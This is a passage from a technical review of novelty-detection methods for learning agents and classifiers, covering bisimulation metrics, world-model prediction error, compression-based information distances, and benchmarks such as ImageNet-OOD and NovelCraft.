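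This gives the novelty threshold a meaning it lacks in an ordinary feature space. With δ = 2, every familiar state differs from some recorded state by at most 2 units of discounted reward. An engineer who knows how large a difference in reward matters can set δ without looking at the distribution of scores.

Some versions scale the formula differently. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the reward difference by 1 − γ, which makes the distance in the example 0.2 instead of 2. Every distance shrinks by the same factor, so dividing the threshold by 10 gives the same novelty judgments as before.

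A bisimulation metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is not strictly a metric because different states can be at distance 0. For example, two states that differ only in the paint on a shelf are at distance 0 if the paint affects neither the rewards nor what happens next.

The maximum over actions also affects which states count as different. Suppose the left button earns 1 and the right button 0 in state x, the rewards are swapped in state y, and each state leads back to itself. The best total is 10 in both states, but d is also 10 because the correct button in one is the wrong button in the other. Many learned versions compare only what the agent's own policy would do, because the maximum is hard to calculate when there are infinitely many actions. This on-policy distance is 0 for a policy that presses the correct button in both states, so it can miss a change that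 would make an agent fail if it kept pressing the same button.

### Learning the distance from images

Calculating the dissimilarity exactly is infeasible for images. Castro and colleagues estimate that, in practice, each round of an iterative calculation takes roughly the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions, in operations. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per round, and reaching a precision of 0.01 takes about 44 rounds at γ = 0.9. The calculation also needs the transition probabilities, which agents seldom know.

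Zhang and colleagues' method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains an encoder so that distances between feature vectors approximate the on-policy metric:

1. Take two past observations, with their actions and rewards, and encode both.
2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next feature vector for each.
3. Add the difference between the rewards to γ times the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, for which there is a short formula.
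4. Adjust the encoder so that the distance between the two feature vectors moves towards this sum.

Suppose two images have feature vectors 1 apart, rewards that differ by 0.2, and predicted successors 2 apart. The target distance is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2, so training pushes the two vectors apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that learn from images. With a plain background, a method that learns to reconstruct the images generally did best. With natural videos playing in the background, DBC did substantially better than the others. They also built a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles. The DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent trained directly on the images. But the DBC agent crashed harder than an agent that learned to predict rewards and features. The driving results come from only three training runs.

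MICo, the method of Castro and colleagues, replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between independently drawn next states, one for each of the two states being compared. This reduces the computation needed for an exact result to the fourth power of the number of states and lets an agent learn the distance from samples without a dynamics model. Adding MICo to several standard agents improved their average scores on 60 Atari games.

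The shortcut causes a problem for novelty detection because a state can be at a positive distance from itself. In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, state x gives a reward of 1 and leads to itself or to a dead end with equal probability. The MICo distance from x to x is about 1.06, so with a threshold of 1, an exact repeat of x would count as novel. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance fixes this, but the corrected distance, unlike the original, can be smaller than the difference in value between two states. In the same example, the corrected distance between x and the dead end is 1.29, while their values differ by 1.8.

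*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) identifies two ways learned on-policy distances can fail. First, if all the rewards so far have been equal, the correct on-policy distance between any two states is 0, and the encoder can collapse to a single point. Second, the distances can grow without limit. With exact dynamics, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no distance can exceed 10, but a learned dynamics model may keep predicting next states that are farther apart than the current ones. DBC's distances grew this way on a cart-pole task that gave rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles.

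Their remedies are to limit the length of the feature vectors, to reward the agent for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, and to train the features to reveal which action the agent took. These changes made learning much more stable. But the length limit also caps the distance at 10 in the case above, no matter how strange the input is.

The distance itself may also contribute little. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods across 370 task configurations with various kinds of distraction, measuring both reward and how well each encoder filtered out the distractions. Training encoders on the distance objective alone brought only a marginal benefit. The best method on tasks without images owed most of its success to predicting its own next features and normalising the feature vectors. Two baselines that learn no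 metric also performed well.

These tests concern learning to act despite distractions, so they are only indirect evidence about novelty. But they suggest that a learned distance may be far from the exact metric even when the agent performs well.

### When the reward is still unknown

The formula requires the reward of the new state, which the agent doesn't know before it acts there. Suppose the new state also leads back to itself, and its unknown reward r lies between 0 and 1. Its distance from the recorded state with reward 0.8 is 10·|r − 0.8|, which can be anything from 0 to 8. With a threshold of 3, the state is novel only if r is below 0.5. The agent can't check this until it has collected r, when a warning may come too late.

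A trained encoder can return a distance immediately because it computes features from the image alone. But it extrapolates that distance from earlier rewards, and it has learned to discard whatever did not affect them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that features learned by a walking robot should transfer to running, which depends on the same quantities, but not to picking up objects, because the encoder discards information about the objects. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding such information could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not encountered.

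This is deliberate feature collapse. If the floor's colour never mattered before, the encoder gives a red floor that marks a hazard nearly the same features as a grey one. The problem gets worse as the encoder gets better at ignoring distractions. A bisimulation metric can therefore be used to judge afterwards whether a change mattered to the task, but it is poor at detecting changes whose importance is new.

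One response is to drop the reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) proposes action-bisimulation, a variant that bases the distance on what the agent can control. An object that the robot can push would then affect the distance even before it has led to any reward or penalty. Something that the robot can't influence, such as an approaching car, might still be missing from the features.

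### Prediction error as a dissimilarity

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current one and the agent's action. If h is the encoder and g predicts the next feature vector, the prediction error is

‖g(h(x_t), a_t) − h(x_{t+1})‖

This measure needs no rewards. It is a learned counterpart of the simulator-based CartPole measure, which Boult and Scheirer describe as an agent's expected prediction error in a world it was not trained for. The learned measure uses the model's weights in place of the record.

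As with the fitted parabola, the error depends on how well a state follows the learned rules, so a state far from all earlier ones can have a low error and a state close to them can have a high one. Pure noise always has a high error. Canaan and colleagues mention a "poem generator" that outputs random characters. No model can predict its next string, so every string would count as novel.

The encoder matters again, because an encoder that gives every image the same features makes those features perfectly predictable. Some world models prevent this by also training the features to reconstruct the image, but the features then keep details that are irrelevant to the task.

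### A bound instead of a hand-set threshold

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction error without choosing a threshold. It defines novelty as a sudden and permanent change in what the agent observes or in how the world responds, so a single sensor glitch does not count.

Their main detector uses DreamerV2, a world model that summarises the past in a history vector h_t and describes the present by a probability distribution over a code z. The detector compares the model's full description of the present, which uses both the history and the current image, with three poorer ones:

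- A is the divergence from the description based on the history alone.
- B is the divergence from the description based on the image alone.
- C is the divergence from the description based on neither.

All three are Kullback–Leibler divergences. The detector flags the observation as novel when

A > C − B

A, the usual measure of surprise, is how much the image changes the model's prediction. In a familiar world, the history predicts well, so A is small. The full description is also much closer to the image-only description than to the one based on nothing, so the limit, C − B, is large. For example, if A = 0.5, B = 2 and C = 6, the limit is 4, and the observation is familiar because A is below it. If the cars in a game suddenly become invisible, A might rise to 7 and B to 3 while C stays at 6. The limit then falls to 3, and the detector raises an alarm because A exceeds it.

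The limit changes with each observation and needs no tuning. Percentile rules and conformal calibration need only familiar data, so Zollicoffer and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that setting a threshold by hand requires some foreknowledge of the novelties. Their inequality also contains a choice, since a rule such as A > 0.9(C − B) would be just as free of tuning once someone had fixed the 0.9. They support their version with intuition and experiments, but it has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

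They tested it in MiniGrid, a grid world with doors and keys, in four Atari games, and in four simulated robot tasks. In each altered environment they ran 300 episodes with an agent that did not adapt. They compared the bound with RIQN, an ensemble of five models that predicts each feature of the next observation and uses tuned thresholds. The table gives the average delay in steps between the first visible sign of the novelty and the alarm, and the AUROC. The AUROC for the bound uses only A as the score, so it doesn't test the moving limit.

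| Novelty | Bound: delay | Bound: AUROC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Freeway: recoloured cars | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.62 | ≥ 0.99 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 | 0.787 | 166.3 | 0.541 |
| Boxing: one arm | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Cart-pole: small disturbances | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.20 | 0.915 |
| Four-legged robot: low damping | 89.8 | 0.512 | 94.3 | 0.426 |

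The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the robot tasks, and this tendency to raise false alarms partly explains why it raised alarms sooner on cart-pole. The bound was also faster to compute than RIQN, by a factor of about 500 on Atari and 1,300 on the robot tasks.

The bound did no better than chance when the damping in the four-legged robot's joints changed, perhaps because the change barely showed in the images. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the method detected recoloured cars at once, although their colour should make no difference to crossing the road. This shows that it measures something other than relevance to the task. A perfect bisimulation metric would ignore the new colours and register the invisible cars only if their invisibility changed the rewards or what happened next.

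What counts as novel also depends on what the agent did during training. In one grid world, an agent that always walked from left to right never saw the back of a door. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, the detector mostly flagged views of the empty side of the door instead, with an accuracy of 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised the accuracy to 0.91. They note that the alarms were technically correct, because the agent had not learned about those views.

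The bound also needs a suitable world model. With a transformer-based one, the delay for the invisible cars rose to 8.35 steps and the AUROC fell to 0.771. Diffusion models that generate the next image directly have no code z to compare, so for these models Zollicoffer and colleagues compared predicted images and went back to a hand-tuned threshold.

### Detecting failures of robot policies

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, which don't include rewards. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system trained only on successful runs that monitors such a robot as it works and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing.

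The first stage of Xu and colleagues' method turns the robot's camera features and joint states, or its planned actions, into one score per step. They compared several scores. For their own, logpZO, they train a flow to map observations from successful runs to Gaussian noise, then score a new observation by the squared length of its noise vector. The score omits the volume term of the density because that term is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Omitting it may also help avoid the kind of reversed ranking that the term caused for house numbers in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments.

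The second stage uses conformal calibration on successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of the task. This guarantees that, if conditions have not changed, a new successful run stays below the thresholds from start to finish with a chosen probability.

Xu and colleagues ran tests on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a simulated run, crumpled the real towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. They used 2,000 runs for the simulated tasks but only 50 for the real ones.

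The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a user would have to choose the score beforehand. logpZO was the most consistent, with the best accuracy in 9 or 10 of the 16 simulated comparisons (the paper gives both numbers) and in 7 of the 12 real ones. The distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, which is close to the framework's minimum rule, was never the best in simulation and was the best once on the real robot.

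logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier detector that compares 256 sampled action plans at every step took 1.45 seconds, too slow for the real robot, and usually raised its alarm later than a successful run would have finished. Sudden rises in logpZO often coincided with visible mishaps, such as the square slipping from the gripper.

The scores do not measure success. The task affects them through the choice of data, since every recorded run achieved the goal. A green towel can therefore raise the score even if the robot cleans up the spill. Xu and colleagues also observed that the scores sometimes relied more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

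On the real robot, most of the scores flagged nearly every run in the altered settings, including successful ones, when their thresholds were set under normal conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Calibrating on successful runs from the altered setting worked better, but this requires knowing that the setting has changed and collecting successful runs there first.

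## Can information measures avoid the choice of a metric?

All the dissimilarities so far depend on a choice of features, rewards or training objective. Algorithmic information theory offers a distance that needs none of these. Under this distance, two states are close if a short computer program can turn either one into the other.

### The information distance

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because very few sequences of that length can be printed by a much shorter program. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. These definitions apply to any digital image or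 sensor recording, since each is a string of bits.

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, define the information distance as the length of the shortest program that computes x from y and also y from x. Up to a small correction, this equals

E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

Taking the maximum makes the distance symmetric. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a blank canvas and the *Mona Lisa*. A short instruction turns the painting into a blank canvas, but the reverse requires a description of the whole painting.

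The distance E is called universal because, for every admissible distance D, there is a constant c such that E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c for all x and y. Li and colleagues call a distance admissible if it is symmetric, if a program can approximate it from above, and if it is the length of a code that turns x into y and back. At most 2^d strings can therefore lie within distance d of any string, which excludes the function that is 0 for identical items and 1 for all others. The inequality holds because a general-purpose computer can use the code behind D once it has the decoder, whose length is c.

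For example, one admissible distance between black-and-white images is the length in bits of a list of the positions of the pixels that differ. For million-pixel images, this distance is about 79 bits when one pixel changes and about 20 million bits for a photographic negative, where every pixel changes. The information distance to the negative is tiny, because "invert every pixel" is a short program. It is also small when the camera moves slightly, a case in which pixel distances fail.

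The information distance E is universal, but it is not necessarily right for novelty. It is small whenever a short program can exploit any similarity between two states, even if the task depends on how they differ. For example, the handwriting experiment counted pages with inverted colours as novel, but under E such a page is familiar once the record contains the original.

Li and colleagues point out that K depends on the choice of computer only up to an additive constant, which is negligible for very long strings but not for a fixed novelty threshold. Suppose someone builds a new computer on which the program "0" turns either of two particular images into the other, and every old program works as before once a "1" is added to its front. The two images are now 1 bit apart, and other distances grow by at most 1 bit. Adding more such programs can make any finite list of pairs close.

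### Why no program can calculate it

No program can calculate K. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and output the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. This program would need perhaps a few thousand bits, yet it would output a string that no program shorter than a million bits can output, which is a contradiction.

A computer can still approximate K(x|y) from above by running all programs side by side on input y. The length of the shortest program that has produced x so far is an upper bound, which falls whenever a shorter one produces x. But there is no way to tell in general whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually produce x.

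Finding a program of at most δ bits that converts between the new state and a recorded one proves that the new state is familiar. But no procedure can confirm novelty for every record and threshold, because a program that short may still turn up later.

E also grows with the size of the objects. Vitányi and colleagues compare the genomes of two related bacteria, *E. coli* with 4.8 million letters and *H. influenzae* with 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the distance between them, so *H. influenzae* comes out closer to an unrelated microbe with 2.2 million letters. The normalised information distance corrects for this:

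NID(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

The normalized information distance lies between 0 and 1, apart from small corrections, and is harder to approximate than E. The upper bounds on its numerator and denominator both fall during the calculation, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) proves that no program can approach the distance steadily from above or from below. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, extend this result to any function whose error never exceeds a fixed value below ½. With a suitable choice of computer, a program that ignores its input and always answers ½ is never off by more than ½, and no program can guarantee a smaller error on all pairs. The error on real data could be much smaller than this worst case, but nobody can calculate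 it.

### Compression as a substitute

The usual substitute replaces K with the size of a compressed file. Since K(xy), the complexity of x followed by y, is roughly K(x) + K(y|x), the numerator above is roughly K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}. If Z(x) is the size of x after compression by a program such as gzip, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y))) / max(Z(x), Z(y))

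Suppose two files compress to 100 and 120 bytes, and the two joined compress to 150. The distance is (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If the files had nothing in common, the joined file would compress to about 220 bytes and the distance would be about 1. If they were identical, an ideal compressor would need no extra space for the second copy, and the distance would be 0.

Real compressors detect only some kinds of regularity. A short program can generate the first million digits of π, but gzip finds hardly any pattern in them. According to *Clustering by compression*, the theory of the normalised information distance does not carry over directly to the normalised compression distance, which is universal only relative to a "normal" compressor. Among other things, such a compressor must need about the same space for two copies of x as for one, and about the same space for two files in either order.

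Not all compressors are normal in practice. The distance of a mitochondrial genome from itself should be 0, but *Information Distance* (2012) reports values between 0.002 and 0.006 with the compressor PPMZ and between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. With gzip and a threshold below 0.5, an exact repeat of a recorded genome would therefore count as novel. The same source found gzip adequate for books. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) raises the question of whether existing compressors are normal for large files.

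An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes, but gzip can refer back only 32 kilobytes. When gzip compresses two copies of the photograph joined end to end, it can't use the first copy to shorten the second, so the distance between the photograph and itself is close to 1.

### Images, sensor streams and feature vectors

The evidence is best for sensor streams. Vitányi and colleagues report a test by Keogh and others, who compared a closely related measure with 51 methods from data-mining conferences on time series such as heartbeats and stock prices. The measure was clearly better at detecting anomalies and at clustering mixed data, and competitive on data from a single domain. Vitányi and several of his co-authors helped develop the compression distance.

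Compression distances are harder to apply to images, and *Image Similarity Using Sparse Representation and Compression Distance* (Guha and Ward, 2012) describes successful uses as scarce. The standard image compressors, JPEG and JPEG2000, are not normal. Guha and Ward consider gzip-type compressors normal, but these work poorly on images, and converting an image into a string of symbols loses information about which parts are next to each other. One way around this is to make a two-frame video of the two images and measure its compressed size, which has worked for classifying textures.

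Guha and Ward's own measure learns a dictionary of small patterns from each image, then counts the average number of patterns it takes to represent each patch of an image, first with that image's dictionary and then with the other's. If image X takes 4 patterns with its own dictionary and 6 with Y's, and Y takes 5 with its own and 9 with X's, the distance is (6 + 9)/(4 + 5) − 1 = 0.67. They report high accuracy in clustering, retrieving and classifying images, but did not design the measure for novelty. It has four settings, including patch size, although they list freedom from parameters as an advantage of compression methods.

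Published tests of compression distance on neural network feature vectors are hard to find. There is reason to expect it to work poorly on them, because most general-purpose compressors rely on repeated sequences of bytes. If every entry of a vector changes by a thousandth, the Euclidean distance between the old and new vectors is tiny, but they share few long byte sequences, so the compression distance may be close to 1. Rounding the entries into bins would restore the repeats, but the distance would then depend on the width and position of the bins, much as Euclidean distance depends on the units. With bin edges at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, 0.51 and 0.59 become the same value, while 0.59 and 0.61 become different ones.

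### Novelty as the editing of a model

*Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) applies description lengths to the agent's model instead of to the states. Alspector, who also co-wrote the 2021 framework, proposes that the more an agent has to edit its model, the harder the novelty is to adapt to.

The proposal relies on the minimum description length principle, under which a good model H of data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the model. In Alspector's example, a model predicts where a telescope will see a planet. The model needs editing if the light is centred somewhere else, but only the noise has increased if the light is centred correctly and more spread out than expected.

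The ideal measure would be the shortest program that turns the old model into the new one, divided by the complexity of the new one. Since this can't be calculated, Alspector suggests compressed sizes, with the edit perhaps as a simple difference:

RED = (C_post − C_pre) / C_post

C_post is the compressed size of the model after adaptation, and C_pre is that of the best model from training alone. If these are 1,000 and 800 bytes, RED is 0.2. Because RED compares sizes, it may be 0 even when the model has changed, for example when an agent replaces "the floor is dry" with a statement of the same length.

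Alspector calls the paper's examples notional. One is a graph of facts about the coronavirus, which at first recorded only that it was an infectious disease and later included its transmission through the air and its structure. Another is a polynomial fitted to data points, which the agent has to replace if new data follow a sine curve. By this standard, the point (10, 100) requires no edit to the model y = x², however far it is from the earlier points.

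Alspector describes a procedure for neural networks that reduces the precision of the weights, writes the network as a string, and compares its compressed sizes before and after training on the novelty. Alspector reports no computed value for any network and says that theoretical and experimental work remains to be done. It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the procedure since. One obstacle is that swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the string but none of the network's outputs, so an edit distance between two such strings would count changes that don't affect what the network computes.

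RED can't serve as a warning either, because it can be measured only after the agent has adapted. For detection, Alspector relies on the mismatch between the model's predictions and the agent's observations, which is a prediction error and needs its own threshold.

### Novelty as failing a membership test

Prijatelj and colleagues, who merged the framework's three spaces into one, start from a set of known items and call anything outside it novel. Their procedure compares a new string with the known strings symbol by symbol. The new string is known if it matches one of them at every symbol, and novel as soon as it has differed from each of them somewhere. If the known strings are 0101 and 0110, the procedure can identify 0011 as novel after two symbols, because both known strings have a 1 in the second position, where 0011 has a 0.

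The sample complexity here is the number of observations the procedure needs, which depends on the order of comparison. If two strings of ten symbols differ in two places and their symbols are compared in random order, the chance of finding a difference within three comparisons is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Whether the procedure halts depends on the known set and the new string:

- With finitely many known strings of finite length, it always halts.
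- If an endless string matches a known one, it never halts, because there is always another symbol to check. If the string differs from all of finitely many known ones, it halts at the last difference it needs.
- With infinitely many known strings in no particular order, it may run forever on a novel string. Sorting the strings allows it to skip most of them.

Halting is not an obstacle in practice for a finite record of digital photographs. If the test compares only the first few bits, it can accept more than exact copies, but what it accepts depends on the encoding. For example, in four-bit binary, the neighbours 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in the first bit, while 8 and 15 (1111) share it.

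For noisy observations, Prijatelj and colleagues replace the known strings with a set of hypotheses about the process that generates the data. The procedure accepts a hypothesis once its probability, given the data, reaches a chosen level p. This alone can't detect novelty, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so one hypothesis can reach p even if all are wrong. Suppose the hypotheses are a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, and 90 of 100 flips are heads. The odds in favor of the 60% coin are then more than a million to one.

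They therefore also check whether the data are typical of the winning hypothesis. Sequences from the 60% coin average about 0.97 bits of surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) per flip. This sequence averages 0.80, about six standard deviations lower, so the set of hypotheses is "misspecified" and the process is novel.

The check has the same weakness as the typicality test for image models. Under a fair coin, 100 heads in a row are exactly as probable as any other sequence of the same length, so they count as typical. Prijatelj and colleagues treat the check as equivalent to measuring the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the observed frequencies and the hypothesis. The two are not equivalent, because the relative entropy here is 1 bit per flip, which would show that the run is unusual.

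They also prove that if there are finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true, the number of observations the procedure needs (its sample complexity) has a probability distribution determined by its moments. These moments, the averages of its powers, are all finite. A program can therefore approximate the distribution as precisely as its resources allow, although stopping early gives an estimate that is too optimistic. The number needed can vary enormously. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 6 flips to become 95% sure that a coin is fair rather than one that lands heads 90% of the time, but about 15,000 to rule out one that lands heads 51% of the time.

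The agent's own estimate assumes that the true process is among its hypotheses, which is false whenever the process is novel. Prijatelj and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to reject all hypotheses also has finite moments, but calculating it requires knowing the true process. The paper reports no experiments.

### A measure of what?

Prijatelj and colleagues describe their dissimilarity measure as comparing two states, but their notation assigns a number to a set of states. Besides ruling out asymmetric dissimilarities, this causes a more serious problem, because they treat the function as a measure in the mathematical sense. A measure adds up over separate items, so the value for two different states a and b would be

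D({a, b}) = D({a}) + D({b})

If a state has no dissimilarity to itself, D({a}) and D({b}) are both 0, so the definition, taken literally, makes the dissimilarity between any two states 0. Using a function of two states, as in the 2021 framework, fixes this and matches the description. The error probably doesn't affect the theorems, because they rely on counting differing symbols or on relative entropy, and the later definition of sample complexity already uses the measure with two arguments.

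### Where the choice has gone

Each of these methods still requires an implicit choice of metric, made by choosing the compressor, the encoding of the model or the data, or the set of hypotheses.

Vitányi and colleagues concede that users have to pick a suitable compressor, but argue that this is easier than picking features because there is a clear criterion: smaller files are better. That is an advantage, as is having bits as a common unit for images, sound and text, since the scale of a learned feature is often arbitrary. But the criterion does not depend on the task. A compressor that stores the grain of a warehouse floor more efficiently produces smaller files, even if the robot only needs to know where the boxes are. A compressor is also harder to inspect than a list of features. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* points out that analysing what a compressor does may not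 reveal which meaningful features it uses.

A set of hypotheses is easier to inspect because someone has to write it down. Like a novelty threshold, it also largely determines what counts as novel. If the set in the example had included a 90% coin, the 90 heads would have been familiar. With a coin for every whole percentage, almost no share of heads could count as novel. The procedure could then detect only a different kind of pattern, such as strict alternation of heads and tails, and it would miss that too if it checked only how often each side came up.

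## Do computed scores agree with novelty in the world?

Checking a novelty score against the world requires an independent judgment of what is novel. A simulator's designer can provide that judgment. For photographs, evaluators nearly always use class labels.

### Class labels as the standard

The usual experiment treats a classifier's training classes as the experience and photographs of other classes as the novelties. The world dissimilarity is 0 for two photographs with the same label and 1 otherwise, and the threshold can be 0.5. A dog on a beach is then familiar if the record contains any dogs, even if all of them were on grass. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses the field's usual terms, calling a new class a semantic shift and a change that leaves the label intact a covariate shift.

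This standard assumes that only the class matters for the task, and that the classes are distinct. The second assumption often fails. One collection of supposedly novel images includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is a familiar ImageNet class. Another includes "basin" as a novel class, but many of the basin pictures could equally be of the familiar class "lakeside". Whether an image counts as novel can also depend on how broad the classes are. If "dog" and "vehicle" are the only familiar classes, a cat belongs to a new one, but the classifier may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat fits a category it already has.

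Many benchmarks also label whole collections, for example by treating every image in ImageNet as familiar and every image in some other collection as novel. The collections differ in their sources and in how people selected the images, so a detector can get a high AUROC by responding to those differences instead of to the new classes.

### New classes and new appearances

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this confusion. It has 31,807 photographs from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the familiar and novel images went through the same collection process. They excluded every class that contains a familiar class or falls under one. They also excluded all living things, because the label hierarchy is unreliable for them ("herbivore", for instance, is not linked to "cattle"). They spent 20 hours picking classes that people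 can visually distinguish from the familiar ones, and 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The baseline was the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely class. A low value counts as a sign of novelty, so the method needs no distance or record. The table shows the average AUROC in per cent for six detectors. In the first two columns, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the novel ones come from OpenImage-O, which has a different source, or from ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, the familiar images are sketches of ImageNet classes and the novel ones are ImageNet-OOD photographs.

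| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ASH-B, which alters the feature vector before the classifier uses it, beat the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse than the baseline on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat it by more than 0.9 points. The two pure distance methods did much worse, but all the networks tested were ordinary convolutional networks, on which both methods are often weak.

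On the sketches, all nine detectors scored below chance. The nearest-neighbour figure means that in about 74% of pairs, a sketch of a familiar kind of object received a higher novelty score than a photograph of a new kind. The detectors were mostly finding what the framework calls faux novelties. That would suit someone who wants to detect a change in camera or image style, but not someone looking for new kinds of object.

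A small change in an image's appearance can noticeably change its novelty score. Yang and colleagues started with a photograph of an ostrich that ViM, which combines features with the classifier's output, scored as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After they zoomed in on the bird, ViM scored the picture as more familiar than only 61.6% of them, although the classifier still gave "ostrich" a probability of 98%. This is one hand-picked image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

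They also tried networks with random weights. They reasoned that nothing is familiar to an untrained network, so detectors using one should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to score blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar. The reasoning is doubtful for a nearest-neighbour detector, because its stored images define what is familiar even when the encoder is random. But the result suggests that some of the sensitivity to appearance comes from the network's design rather than its training.

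Another standard counts an image as novel if the classifier gets it wrong, which includes every image from a new class and any mislabelled image from a familiar class. By this standard, the baseline beat every other detector in all five comparisons. Max-Logit, which uses the largest raw class score, was 0.7 points better than the baseline at finding ImageNet-OOD's new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding errors. It tends to score mislabelled images from familiar classes as familiar, which is correct for detecting new classes but harmful when deciding whether to trust the classifier.

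Rainey and colleagues found the same mismatch with radar images. Their nearest-neighbour detector flagged more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real ones, but the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. They also tested 114 real images taken from a steeper angle. Of the four networks they examined, the one whose detector flagged the most of these images (95.6%) also classified them most accurately.

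### Novel objects in a game world

Most of these photographs show one large object near the centre. A robot more often sees a cluttered scene with something odd at the edge. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) provides recordings of such scenes from a modified version of the video game Minecraft. In each episode, an automated agent collects wood and rubber and builds a pogo stick, producing a sequence of roughly 50 images. At each step the game also outputs a text file listing every object and its position.

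The researchers added something new in some episodes. Of the 53 novelties, 51 are objects with no effect on the task, such as a jukebox. The other two are a fence that blocks access to trees and a kind of tree that yields more wood. The researchers treated five settings as familiar, including the standard one and the fence, and kept 44 novelties for the test.

Only some images in a modified episode show the novelty. To label them, Feeney and colleagues rebuilt each view in 3D software from the recorded positions and measured how much of the image the novel object filled. They scored only images in which it filled at least 1%, because the reconstruction was too imprecise below that size. The ground truth comes from the world state, as the framework's oracle requires, but it also depends on the cut-off they chose.

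The table gives the results for single images. The last column is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | Mahalanobis distance, with an encoder trained for it | 74.5 | 90.7 |
| ODIN | classifier confidence after a slight change to the image | 70.5 | 100 |
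| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing small patches of the image | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| One-class SVM | position relative to a boundary around familiar features | 58.4 | 90.3 |
| Deep ensemble | average confidence of five classifiers | 55.4 | 100 |

The autoencoder, the only one of the five detectors that doesn't use a classifier, came third on AUROC but raised the fewest false alarms at this threshold. Even so, only 29% of its alarms were correct. Flagging every image would have made 25% correct, because Feeney and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the images are novel. At thresholds strict enough for 80% of the alarms to be correct, every detector caught less than 3% of the novel images.

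The deep ensemble scored highest, at 62.1%, on one measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of novelties caught. This result is probably an artefact of tied scores. A detector that gives every image the same score has a precision of 25% when it flags everything and, by convention, 100% when it flags nothing. The area under a straight line between those two points is 62.5%. The ensemble's other results, near chance and with 100% false positives, also suggest that many of its scores were tied.

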